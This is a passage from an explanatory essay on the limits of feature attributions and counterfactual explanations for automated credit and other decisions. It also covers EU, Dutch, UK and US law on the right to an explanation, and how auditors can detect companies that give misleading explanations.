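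Later researchers questioned how general these failures are. The 2023 paper *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* describes a revised test that uses pictures combining several objects, so that a good map has to highlight a different place for each object. Guided BackProp passes this version, which makes it look better than it did in 2018. Pictures of a single object seem to make the test harder to pass, because almost any map will highlight the object. Someone who examines one picture of one object still can't tell whether the map reflects the network.

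Explanations of models trained on tables of data can have the same problem. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) trained one model to diagnose breast cancer with 96% accuracy and another of the same kind on random labels. The SHAP explanations of the two models were hard to tell apart.

### What an attribution can't tell an applicant

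*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that when SHAP or Integrated Gradients indicates that income counted against an applicant, it doesn't generally follow that a higher income would help her, though she will probably conclude that it would.

Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A complete method's attributions add up to the difference between the output being explained and the average output for the reference data. When a model adds up a separate effect for each feature, a linear method bases each feature's attribution on that feature's effect alone. Both properties sound desirable, and people often cite them as reasons to trust SHAP.

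Suppose a model uses only income, gives an applicant a risk of 0.6, and gives people in the reference data an average risk of 0.4. Completeness requires the attribution for income to equal the difference, 0.2, whether a small rise in her income would lower her risk or raise it. The attribution compares her with people whose incomes may be very different from hers, but she wants to know how a small change in her own income would affect her risk.

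The theorem extends this to models with many features. Suppose a user has to decide from an attribution whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. Let sensitivity be the probability of answering "raise" when that is correct, and specificity the probability of answering "lower" when that is correct, each for the model on which the user does worst. Then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

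Ignoring the attribution and tossing a coin scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so nobody can guarantee to do better than the coin. The proof requires that the possible models include functions made of a few straight pieces, a condition neural networks easily meet, and that some of the reference data lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. It doesn't apply if the user knows that the model is linear.

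This is a worst-case result, but Bilodeau and colleagues also show that attributions can mislead outside the worst case. When a model is drawn at random from a very simple family of one-feature models, the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They also ran experiments on eight standard datasets. For each one, they trained ten neural networks, took 20 test cases, and moved each feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range to measure how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing, both at predicting whether to raise or lower a feature and at identifying features that the model was sensitive to. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

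A Shapley value near zero can also mislead people. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that interpreted near-zero Shapley values as meaning that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' overall survival. In the two-feature example, if 99% of the population had low incomes, the Shapley value of income would be only 0.0055, but the applicant could still reverse the refusal by earning more.

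They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. For example, one can test whether a higher income would help by trying higher incomes. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) suggests scoring groups of features instead of single ones. It proves that ordinary attributions can fail even for very simple functions when features are correlated, and that group attributions can succeed. This makes sense for the refused applicant, because the model responded to the combination of low income and debt, and the only difficulty was how to divide the effect between them.

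### Tests from 2026

Recent tests suggest that attributions do contain real information about which inputs matter, but much less about the direction in which they push.

The most favourable result comes from *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), which tested explanations of a small language model that makes quick decisions, such as whether a medical case is an emergency. The test deleted the words that each explanation method ranked as most important and measured how much the model's confidence fell. LIME, KernelSHAP and a new variant of SHAP consistently did better than both a random ranking and a ranking made by deleting one word at a time. In one task, deleting the new variant's top words lowered the probability of the model's answer by 0.66. However, the test and the methods both rely on the assumption that deleting a word shows how it affected the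 decision, when the model may also be confused by the gaps in the text.

How well the methods work also depends on the data. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested SHAP and LIME on groups of models that were about equally accurate. On a scale where random attributions score about 0, SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71 for California house prices. For wine quality, they scored 0.29 and 0.31. The wine data consists of 11 chemical measurements that tend to rise and fall together, which makes it harder to tell which of them mattered. Financial data is often correlated in the same way, since people with low incomes tend to have smaller savings and more debt.

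*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) changed 116 features inside a language model and compared the effects with what SHAP had implied. SHAP had some success identifying which features had large effects, with correlations of 0.26 and 0.28 in two versions of the test. For the direction of the effects, the correlations were −0.05 and −0.16, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. The weights of a simple linear model predicted the direction much better, with a correlation of 0.41. The setting is very different from a loan application, but the results fit what Bilodeau and colleagues found.

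Even a faithful explanation may not help people make better decisions. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues had 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, review cases with a model's score and either no explanation or one of eight versions of SHAP. Across 3,735 reviews, none of the versions made people more accurate, but explanations made them more confident. The usual automatic measures of an explanation's quality, including faithfulness, didn't reliably predict which explanations people found clear or which made them confident. A company that chose its explanations by these measures could make its analysts more confident without making them more accurate.

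### When the giver and the receiver want different things

A company could also produce misleading explanations on purpose, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019). Using records of defendants, American communities and German borrowers, they built models that decided purely by race or gender and disguised them so that the explanations would look harmless. LIME ranked a harmless feature first in every test case for the first two datasets and in 91% of cases for the third. SHAP was harder to fool, but the simplest version of the disguise still kept race or gender out of first place in at least 84% of cases.

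Bordt and colleagues argue that deliberate disguise isn't even necessary. They distinguish cooperative settings, where the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it want the same thing, from adversarial settings, where their interests conflict. A developer looking for faults in her own model is in a cooperative setting. So, to a large extent, is a company that builds a tool for diagnosing skin cancer together with the doctors who will use it. A bank explaining a refusal to a customer who may sue is in an adversarial setting. The bank would like an explanation that the customer can't challenge, and it has several legitimate-looking ways to get one:

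- It can choose the method. Four popular methods gave visibly different explanations of the same income prediction from the same model.
- It can choose the model. A linear model and a random forest (a collection of decision trees) agreed on 94% of predictions about diabetes, but their SHAP explanations could differ even when the predictions were the same.
- It can choose the reference data. In an artificial example with two groups of people, changing the reference data from one group to everybody moved almost the whole attribution from one feature to the other.
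- It can choose among counterfactuals. On German credit data, more than 100 were available for each person. Fewer than half of those that worked for one model also worked for another that made the same decision.

In the two-feature example, a lender that feared a complaint about turning away poor people could compare the applicant with the population and report 0.11 for income and 0.81 for debt. A lender that was proud of its caution about income could compare the applicant with a different population. Either lender could hand over its code and data, and an expert would find nothing wrong with the calculation.

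Bordt and colleagues argue, more fundamentally, that a complicated model usually has no single true reason for a decision, so there is nothing to compare an explanation with. A bank that picks the more convenient of two valid attributions therefore hasn't misstated anything, unlike a witness who lies in court about what happened. Trust doesn't solve this problem. People learn to trust an expert whose advice proves right over many years, and an expert who expects to be consulted again has a reason to be honest, but a refused applicant usually gets one explanation and never returns.

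An examiner might be able to check whether an explanation matches the model, but only if she can run the model on cases of her choice. Bordt and colleagues say that an examiner who can do this should ignore the explanations and test the model directly, for instance by comparing how it treats different groups. This is good advice for an examiner, but it doesn't help an applicant much, because she usually can't run the model and has only the explanation she receives.

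### Can better rules rescue the explanations?

A regulator could take away several of the lender's choices by requiring every lender to use the same method with the same reference data, such as all applicants in the previous year. The lender in the example could then no longer switch from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.11 and 0.81, and explanations from different lenders would be easier to compare. But the regulator would have to decide which comparison is right, and Bordt and colleagues note that there are no clear criteria for this in problems such as lending. A lender could also still choose among equally accurate models. Explanations would be more consistent under a fixed rule, but they could still mislead people about what to change.

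Another proposal is to report how uncertain an explanation is. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that LIME relies on random samples, so two runs can give different answers, and that users should know this. Reporting a range is easy and would stop people from reading too much into a small difference between two features. But the range only covers uncertainty about the calculation. The Shapley values in the two-feature example would still disagree, even though they are all exact and their ranges would have no width.

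Giving people several explanations seems more promising. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering a varied set of counterfactuals, since any single one may mention only things that a person can't change. Two would be enough for the refused applicant, who would have got the loan either with a higher income or without the debt. From these she would learn almost everything about how the model handled her application, and neither depends on a reference population. The approach becomes less useful when there are 100 counterfactuals and the lender chooses which five to show. Someone would have to set a rule for choosing them, such as including the easiest change for each feature the applicant can influence.

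Researchers can also reduce disagreement by changing the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. This would help users who don't know which method to believe, but methods that share a weakness can agree on a wrong explanation.

The strongest case for these methods is in debugging. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it classified 94% of test messages correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The program would have been useless on messages from anywhere else, which was not apparent from its accuracy score.

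The explanation was useful because it suggested something the developers could check, either by counting how often the word appeared in each group or by removing the headers and retraining the program. It didn't have to be entirely faithful for that. A wrong suggestion would have wasted an afternoon of their time. Bordt and colleagues accept this use, and *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* treats explanations as one signal among several for people who test models.

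But an explanation given with good intentions can still be inaccurate. Krishna and colleagues had 25 people compare pairs of explanations. Of these, 20 had used such methods in their own work, for example to debug their models, yet most of the responses showed no principled way to decide which explanation to believe. The developers of the message classifier were better off because they had the data and the model, and could check whether LIME was right.

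## What does the law require to be explained to the person affected?

In February 2025, the EU's highest court ruled that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation, which scholars had debated for almost nine years. The case concerned a phone contract that cost €10 a month. A person disadvantaged by an automated decision can now demand an explanation of how the company actually used their data, but the company may still choose an opaque model.

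### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR lets a company automate a significant decision only if this is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask about "the logic involved", but a firm that hasn't made a decision of this kind is usually required to explain much less.

This seemed to exempt firms that only calculate scores. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, predicts how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court documents, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

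The Court of Justice of the European Union (2023) ruled that calculating a score can itself be the automated decision, if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. The judges were worried about a gap in the law if the bank alone was treated as making the decision. SCHUFA would then owe OQ no explanation, and the bank generally couldn't give her one because it didn't know how the score worked.

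Mary Louis had much the same problem in Massachusetts, where her would-be landlord and SafeRent each held the other responsible for the decision. Under the European ruling, a firm like SafeRent would probably have owed her an explanation if landlords usually followed its scores. How the ruling applies is less clear when a bank overrules the score in, say, a quarter of cases. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone objects, so a scoring firm must qualify for one of the three exceptions from the start.

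### The €10 phone contract

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused to give a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered her attempt to find out why in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of its assessment to CK. The agency challenged the order, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her anything more. It had already given her a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. In October 2019 a federal court held that this didn't enable her to understand how the agency had reached the score. The ruling became final, but the agency sent her nothing further. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for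 enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough.

CK went to court again. The Vienna court noticed something odd: the score that the agency had disclosed to her showed very good credit, while the assessment behind the refusal evidently showed the opposite. It appointed an expert, who concluded that the agency had to disclose at least

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex,
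- the mathematical formula,
- the value that CK had received for each factor, and
- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

So that CK could check these, the expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required all this. The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to an explanation of how the automated mechanism works and of the result it produced for them. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because she could not be expected to follow either. The company must explain the calculation even if it is complex.

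For a credit profile like CK's, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. The Court left the national court to decide whether such an answer is adequate. In general, the Court only interprets EU law and the national court then decides the dispute, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The interpretation also binds other national courts that face a similar question.

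The Court relied partly on Recital 71, the non-binding passage at the centre of the scholars' dispute, to interpret Article 15, which is binding. This brought it close to the position of Selbst and Powles.

### Who checks a secret explanation?

The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal requirement, so a clear description of some other calculation is not enough. The Court said that if the agency had really assessed CK one way for the phone company and another way for her, it would have to explain why the results differed.

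CK will find it harder to check whether the explanation she received is faithful. The Vienna court had feared that a company could supply false information. The expert's list was meant to prevent this, but the Court of Justice did not adopt it. Instead, a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the protected information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret. The Court held that this was incompatible with the GDPR, which requires the interests to be weighed in each case.

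The authority or court is therefore the body that can examine the model. The GDPR procedure doesn't include the published commitment that Kroll and colleagues proposed, so it can't show whether the company supplied a different formula from the one it used. A judge still needs records or test cases to establish that the formula produced the decision.

### Which explanations meet the European standard?

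A company with a readable model can explain its decisions most easily. It can show the applicant the same table of points it used to make the decision, with her entries marked. But a technically readable model doesn't guarantee a lawful explanation. An expert could inspect a list of 200 rules in an afternoon, yet the list would probably fail the Court's requirement that an explanation be concise and intelligible. The company would have to pick out the rule that decided the case.

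Counterfactuals look like the best option for an opaque model. They can be entirely true of the model, and the Court's suggestion practically describes them. But telling someone "you would have got the contract at a different address" reveals little about procedure or principles. The Court also didn't specify which variations the company must report, or how many, so the company could choose the ones least likely to cause a complaint.

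Feature attributions fit the legal requirements less well. SHAP can list the data that contributed to a score, but Bilodeau and colleagues showed that an applicant can't reliably infer from the attribution for income how a different income would have affected the score. Surrogate models have a more basic problem because they describe a procedure the company didn't apply.

### The Dutch draft guidance

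In April 2026, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published draft guidance on these questions that is more specific than the judgment. According to a law firm's summary, Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), the authority distinguishes two explanations. The general explanation describes the process, the categories of data it may use and the overall weight of each factor. Companies should always offer it, usually before they decide. The personal explanation covers the data used in the individual case, the weights and intermediate steps that led to the result, and how the data relate to the decision. People can ask for it after the decision, and the company normally has a month to answer.

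The authority wants companies to put the most relevant facts first, let people click through to the details, and state things plainly. A Dutch court had found words such as "may" and "possibly" too unclear for an explanation.

The draft recounts a Finnish case in which a man asked why his loan application had been refused automatically. He learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or had spoken Swedish as his first language. As with the law-school example in Wachter and colleagues' paper, the personal explanation revealed that the decision relied on characteristics nobody could reasonably ask him to change.

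PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) gives the fullest account of what the draft says about different models, which it places on a scale from "insightful" to "opaque". At the readable end are small decision trees, short sets of rules and small regression models. The authority's example predicts the price of a house in Groningen:

price = €100,000 + €5,000 × floor area in square metres

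If a model always adds €5,000 for each extra square metre, a reader can immediately explain any of its predictions. Large decision trees, regressions with many variables and some neural networks are in the middle of the explainability scale, and a company may be able to explain them with SHAP, LIME or counterfactuals. The authority warns that none of these techniques yet explains a decision completely enough for the person affected to check it, so the company may have to add other information.

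The most complex models have many inputs whose effects change direction or depend on one another. The authority thinks that no existing technique explains these models well enough for automated decisions. Before using such a model, a company has to establish whether it can meet its duty to explain.

The draft also covers language models. Asking a language model why it made a decision doesn't produce a valid explanation, because the model can't examine its own parameters or training. If asked for the square root of 9, a model might answer 3 and add that 3 times 3 is 9. This is a good reason to accept the answer, which makes it a justification in Miller's sense, but it doesn't explain how the model arrived at the answer. The distinction matters in practice because an applicant would find a chatbot's fluent paragraph much easier to read than a list of SHAP values, and might well trust it more.

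The authority seems stricter here than the Court of Justice. The Court accepted that describing how different data would have changed the result could be enough, whereas the authority considers such counterfactuals incomplete on their own. Its draft guidance is a regulator's reading of the law, and a court could disagree. In its notice for a CPDP workshop in May, *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, the authority said it planned to publish the guidance later in 2026.

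### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software had blocked drivers' accounts in Europe, leaving those drivers unable to earn through the platform. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection authority, CNIL, the case began in 2020 when a human rights organisation complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority took over the case because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam.

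The authority objected to two kinds of blocking, and in its view no human took part in either. Uber temporarily suspended drivers whom its systems flagged for suspected fraud, for example because they seemed to have taken detours to raise the fare or accepted trips they didn't intend to complete. It also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, in some cases permanently. The authority separately found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

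Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber disputes much of this. The company says its policies include human review and a chance to challenge a suspension, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it never automated permanent deactivations. It argues that the fine is disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year and excludes drivers suspended for suspected fraud.

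Uber has appealed, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The fine is the second-largest under the GDPR, though at about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 worldwide turnover it is well below the 4% maximum. It may be reduced or annulled. About 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines that authorities had announced by May 2026 had been annulled or was under legal challenge.

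A readable model would not have spared Uber the fine. Drivers could easily understand a rule that deactivates anyone whose rating falls below a certain level, but the authority's main complaint was that a computer applied the rule without a person looking at the case. The published accounts don't divide the fine between the lack of human review and the lack of information, so we can't tell how much Uber would have been fined for a poor explanation alone.

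### Laws that are changing

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22, the, article behind the Uber fine. The proposal would replace the individual right with a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, and would state that a company may automate a decision even if a human could have made it. It was not yet law when the authority fined Uber, and PPC Land observes that the case would have looked different under it. The Dutch government has warned that parts of the wider package would undermine core principles of data protection.

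Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a further right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including many used in credit, employment and public benefits. The person affected can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right also applies when a human made the final decision with the system's help. Much of this right depends on the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which the EU has postponed from August 2026 to December 2027.

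The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU, and loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Companies can now automate significant decisions more freely, with tighter limits when they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decisions, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. The British regulator issued draft guidance in March 2026, which Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026) describes as the regulator's first detailed interpretation of the new rules. The consultation ran until 29 May, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026).

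### American notices and the choice of comparison

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before anyone used machine learning to make those decisions. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, requires a lender that refuses an application to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough, so a lender could not lawfully give "324, minimum 443" as its reason for refusing a loan. The rule covers credit and would not ordinarily apply to an apartment application like Louis's.

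The American duty is narrower than the European one. The lender has to name the factors but need not say how they counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is acceptable. The official commentary on the regulation describes two ways to select the reasons from a scoring system, and the lender may use either. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. These comparisons can produce different reasons for the same refusal, much as the choice of reference population changed the Shapley values in the earlier example of income and debt.

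California's privacy regulations give people a right to learn the logic of an automated system that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in a significant decision, such as one about housing, lending or work. The business must tell them the outcome and help them understand how the system used their information to produce its output. Businesses that already use such systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

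### Does any law require a readable model?

These laws regulate what a company tells people, but none of them requires it to use an interpretable model. The table compares what each tradition can offer.

| Duty | Readable model | Explanation of an opaque model |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR: procedure and principles actually applied | The model's own calculation, if it is short enough | Counterfactuals may be enough; surrogates can describe the wrong procedure |
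| Dutch draft: weights and steps in the individual case | The company can read them from the model | Attributions supply weights, but the authority considers them incomplete |
| AI Act: the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Covers the system's part, but not what a human added | The same, with the risk of an unfaithful account |
| Regulation B: specific principal reasons | The factors that cost the applicant most | Attributions or tests of the model can supply a list |
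| California: how the system produced the output | The model's own calculation, in plain words | Counterfactuals and attributions can help, but each leaves something out |

The Dutch draft comes closest to requiring a readable model. If a company must explain every automated decision, it can't lawfully make those decisions with a model so opaque that no technique can adequately explain it. This is an indirect version of Rudin's demand, but Rudin wants companies to prove that no readable model would be good enough, while the Dutch authority would accept any model the company can explain. A better explanation technique could therefore make an opaque model acceptable to the authority without answering Rudin's objection.

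Companies can also avoid the GDPR's duty by having a person make the final decision, as long as that person has real authority and uses it. This may be better for the applicant, but the person could rely on an opaque score without understanding it. Until the postponed rules of the AI Act apply, the applicant may have no clear right to learn how the score affected the decision.

### Fewer appeals

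In the GDPR, explanations exist mainly so that people can contest decisions. One experiment suggests that they can have the opposite effect. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from UCD Smurfit School, a Dublin business school, describes a study with Trinity College Dublin in which 859 UK adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group received an explanation of how the AI worked in general, another received an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation.

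| Average on a seven-point scale | No explanation | How the AI worked | How it reached the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 | 4.33 |

Explanations also raised participants' confidence in the reliability of the process from 2.82 to 4.22 and their emotional trust in it from 2.72 to 3.60. The researchers attribute most of this increase to participants feeling fairly treated. Feeling respected was the strongest factor, accounting for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust.

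These results can be read favourably. People who understand a decision may see that it was correct and save themselves a pointless appeal, one of the benefits the Dutch authority promises to organisations. A court that explains its decision also shows the losing side more respect, which has value even if the result stays the same. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, an article on the right to an explanation in court, similarly distinguishes the value of contesting a decision to correct errors from its value as a form of respect for the person.

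The small difference between the two explanations' effects is a reason for doubt. Explaining how the AI works in general lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, compared with 0.93 for explaining the recommendation itself. A person can't learn from the general explanation whether the AI made a mistake in her case, so most of the reduction didn't require any information about the individual decision. If an explanation can discourage people from appealing without helping them judge whether they should, it will presumably discourage some who would have won.

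That would weaken accountability in Bovens's sense, because a forum that asks fewer questions finds fewer errors. A company or court could improve its explanations until complaints fell, then treat that as evidence that its decisions had become fairer. The danger is greatest for opaque models, because their explanations can be convincing but false. Even an accurate explanation of a readable model could reassure someone whose eviction record was wrong.

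The participants only imagined losing a case, and even with an explanation their average intention to appeal stayed above the middle of the scale. Real litigants have more at stake and must also consider lawyers' fees and deadlines. The reported results don't compare correct rulings with mistaken ones, which would settle the matter. Researchers could plant errors in half of the rulings, explain them all, and see who appeals. If explanations reduced appeals against the correct rulings but not against the mistaken ones, they would do what the Court of Justice intended for CK.

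## What can an auditor learn from explanations supplied by the company?

An auditor can check an explanation better than a refused applicant can, because she can request many decisions and explanations, choose the cases herself and compare the answers. How much she learns depends on what the company lets her see and whether it answers honestly.

### Four kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses some terms from software testing to describe an auditor's access to a model. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and look at the outputs. White-box access lets the auditor run the model and examine everything inside it, such as a neural network's weights. Outside-the-box access adds information about how the company built and uses the model, including its training data, documentation and internal test results.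 A fourth kind, common when the law requires explanations, is black-box access with an explanation attached to each output.

| Access | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | How the system treats the cases the auditor sends, including differences between groups | Faults in cases she didn't think to send, or whether customers get the same answers |
| Outputs with explanations | Which features are worth testing, and sometimes which ones the model uses | Whether the explanations are true of the model |
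| The model itself | How it calculates any output | What data it learned from, or whether the company really uses it |
| The model with its data and records | Where a fault came from, and what the system computed in a past case | Anything the company didn't record or recorded falsely |

An auditor can learn useful things from outputs alone, for example by submitting the same application twice with only the applicant's sex changed, or by submitting thousands and comparing approval rates. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least this much access, partly because the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. That guarantee holds only if the company treats the auditor's applications the same way as everyone else's.

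Casper and colleagues also object that there are far too many possible inputs to test, so the auditor has to guess where the problems are. They add that she can't study the parts of a system separately, for example to tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it, and that a system may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while relying on biased reasoning.

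### What one honest counterfactual reveals

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) calculates how many fewer queries an auditor needs when she has explanations. The auditor wants to know whether a hidden model uses a particular feature, such as a postcode that might stand in for race. Without explanations, she can send the model random pairs of applications that are identical except for the postcode. If any pair gets two different decisions, the model uses the postcode.

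Suppose she wants to detect any feature that changes the decision in at least a share ε of such pairs. A random pair fails to reveal the feature with a probability of at most 1 − ε, so *n* pairs all fail with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−ε*n*). To keep this risk below δ, she needs about

*n* = (1/ε) ln(1/δ)

pairs. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is 300 pairs, or 600 queries. The method works for any model.

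Now suppose the auditor knows that the model is a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and approves anyone who reaches a threshold. With each decision, the company also gives her the closest counterfactual. If there are two features, a straight line separates approvals from refusals. The shortest path from the applicant to that line is perpendicular to it, and so is the vector of weights. The change from the applicant to the counterfactual is therefore a multiple of the weights, and a feature with a weight of zero doesn't change. The same is true with more features, so a single query always answers her question.

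Other kinds of explanation help less. An anchor explanation describes a region around the applicant in which everyone, or nearly everyone, gets the same decision. In the worst case, it covers only points whose decisions the auditor could already have worked out. If the threshold is zero, for instance, doubling all of an approved applicant's features can't change the decision, so an anchor consisting of such multiples adds nothing. The auditor then needs about as many queries as she would to learn the whole classifier without explanations. In an experiment with census data, more typical anchors cut the number of queries by more than half.

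For a decision tree, the natural explanation is the path of questions that led to the decision. If the postcode is on the path, the auditor knows the tree uses it. If it isn't, she changes one of the applicant's features to explore another branch, and in the worst case she needs about as many queries as the tree has nodes. The average was much lower in tests. For a tree with 1,030 nodes trained on credit data, it was 54 queries, compared with 905 for random testing.

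The single-query result assumes an honest company and a linear model. A neural network's decision boundary can curve, so a feature that doesn't change in one applicant's counterfactual may still matter for another applicant.

### A true answer to the wrong question

A small example shows what can go wrong when the company isn't honest. A lender secretly approves applicants when

3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ ≥ 10

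An applicant at (0, 0) has a total of 0, so the lender refuses her. To find the closest counterfactual, we move from (0, 0) in the direction of the weights, (3, 4), until the total reaches 10. This happens at (1.2, 1.6), since 3 × 1.2 + 4 × 1.6 = 10, and the distance is 2. Both numbers have changed, so the auditor knows that the lender uses both features. The auditor also learns from the sizes of the changes that the weights are in the ratio 3 to 4.

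Suppose the lender wants to hide the second feature and answers (3.34, 0) instead. The auditor tests this point and the lender approves it, because the total is 10.02, so the applicant would indeed have got the loan with 3.34 on the first feature. But the lender lied in presenting this as the *closest* counterfactual, and an auditor who believed it would conclude that the second feature had no weight.

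An auditor could expose the lie by querying (1.21, 1.61), just past the real counterfactual. The total there is 10.07, so the lender approves, and the point is only about 2.01 from the applicant. But the auditor doesn't know where to look. Yadav and colleagues suggest testing random points closer to the applicant than the supposed counterfactual. In this example, the lender would approve about 14% of such points, so testing 20 of them would expose the lie about 95% of the time. With 20 features and the same distances, the lender would approve only about one such point in 800.

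If the auditor already suspects the second feature, she can raise that feature alone. The lender approves (0, 2.5), which exposes the lie and shows that the second feature affects the decision. She could have run this ordinary test of a pair without any explanation. Yadav and colleagues similarly conclude that when the company is likely to lie, checking an anchor takes more samples than ignoring it and testing random pairs.

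The lender may not need to lie. If it had said it prefers counterfactuals with the fewest changes, (3.34, 0) would be a good answer, since (1.2, 1.6) changes two features. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a lender refuses a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. Of the five counterfactuals available, the one with the fewest changes raises her income to €28,000 and changes her gender to male. The lender would rather not mention gender, so it adopts a standard measure of distance instead. By that measure, the best counterfactual is an income of €26,000, a permanent job and an age of 31.

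Both measures are defensible, and the auditor sees only the one the lender discloses. Hinns and colleagues found that cherry-picking was very hard to detect, even with full access to the procedure that generates the explanations, because honest explanations often varied by more than the change cherry-picking made. They recommend standardising the procedure rather than trying to catch cherry-picking afterwards, but a standard procedure still has to be run on the real model.

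### The bouncer problem

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare a company that explains its decisions remotely to a bouncer who turns a woman away because of the colour of her skin but tells her it is because of her white shoes. She knows her shoes are white, but she can't see whether the bouncer turns away everyone in white shoes.

Software can do the same thing in three steps:

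1. It makes the decision with a model that uses forbidden features.
2. It creates a second model that uses only acceptable features and makes the same decision about this applicant.
3. It explains the second model.

The explanation is consistent with everything the applicant knows. A second model that uses only acceptable features can always be found, because it has to match the first model's decision for only one person, and half of all possible yes-or-no models using those features do. A single explanation therefore can't prove that the company is lying. With a decision tree, the company can produce the second model by removing the forbidden questions and keeping the branches that this applicant would have followed.

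An auditor can detect the lie by comparing several decisions. If the bouncer turns one person away for wearing white shoes but lets in someone else wearing them, the shoes weren't the real reason. Le Merrer and Trédan call two people an incoherent pair if they have the same acceptable features but get different decisions. They prove that a model that relies on forbidden features always has at least one such pair.

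To see how easily someone could find one, they trained 30 neural networks on German credit records and treated four features as forbidden. They then swapped in other real applicants' values for these features and counted how often the decision changed.

| Feature replaced | Decisions that changed | Pairs needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.86% | 490 |
| Sex and status | 0.27% | 2,555 |
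| Age | 1.40% | 368 |
| Being a foreigner | 2.27% | 301 |
| All four | 4.25% | 160 |

Putting random values into one forbidden feature at a time changed 8.09% of decisions, but a company might notice that the resulting profiles were artificial. The numbers of pairs in the table come from Le Merrer and Trédan and seem somewhat high. A direct calculation from the average rates gives about 106 pairs for all four features and 1,700 for sex and status.

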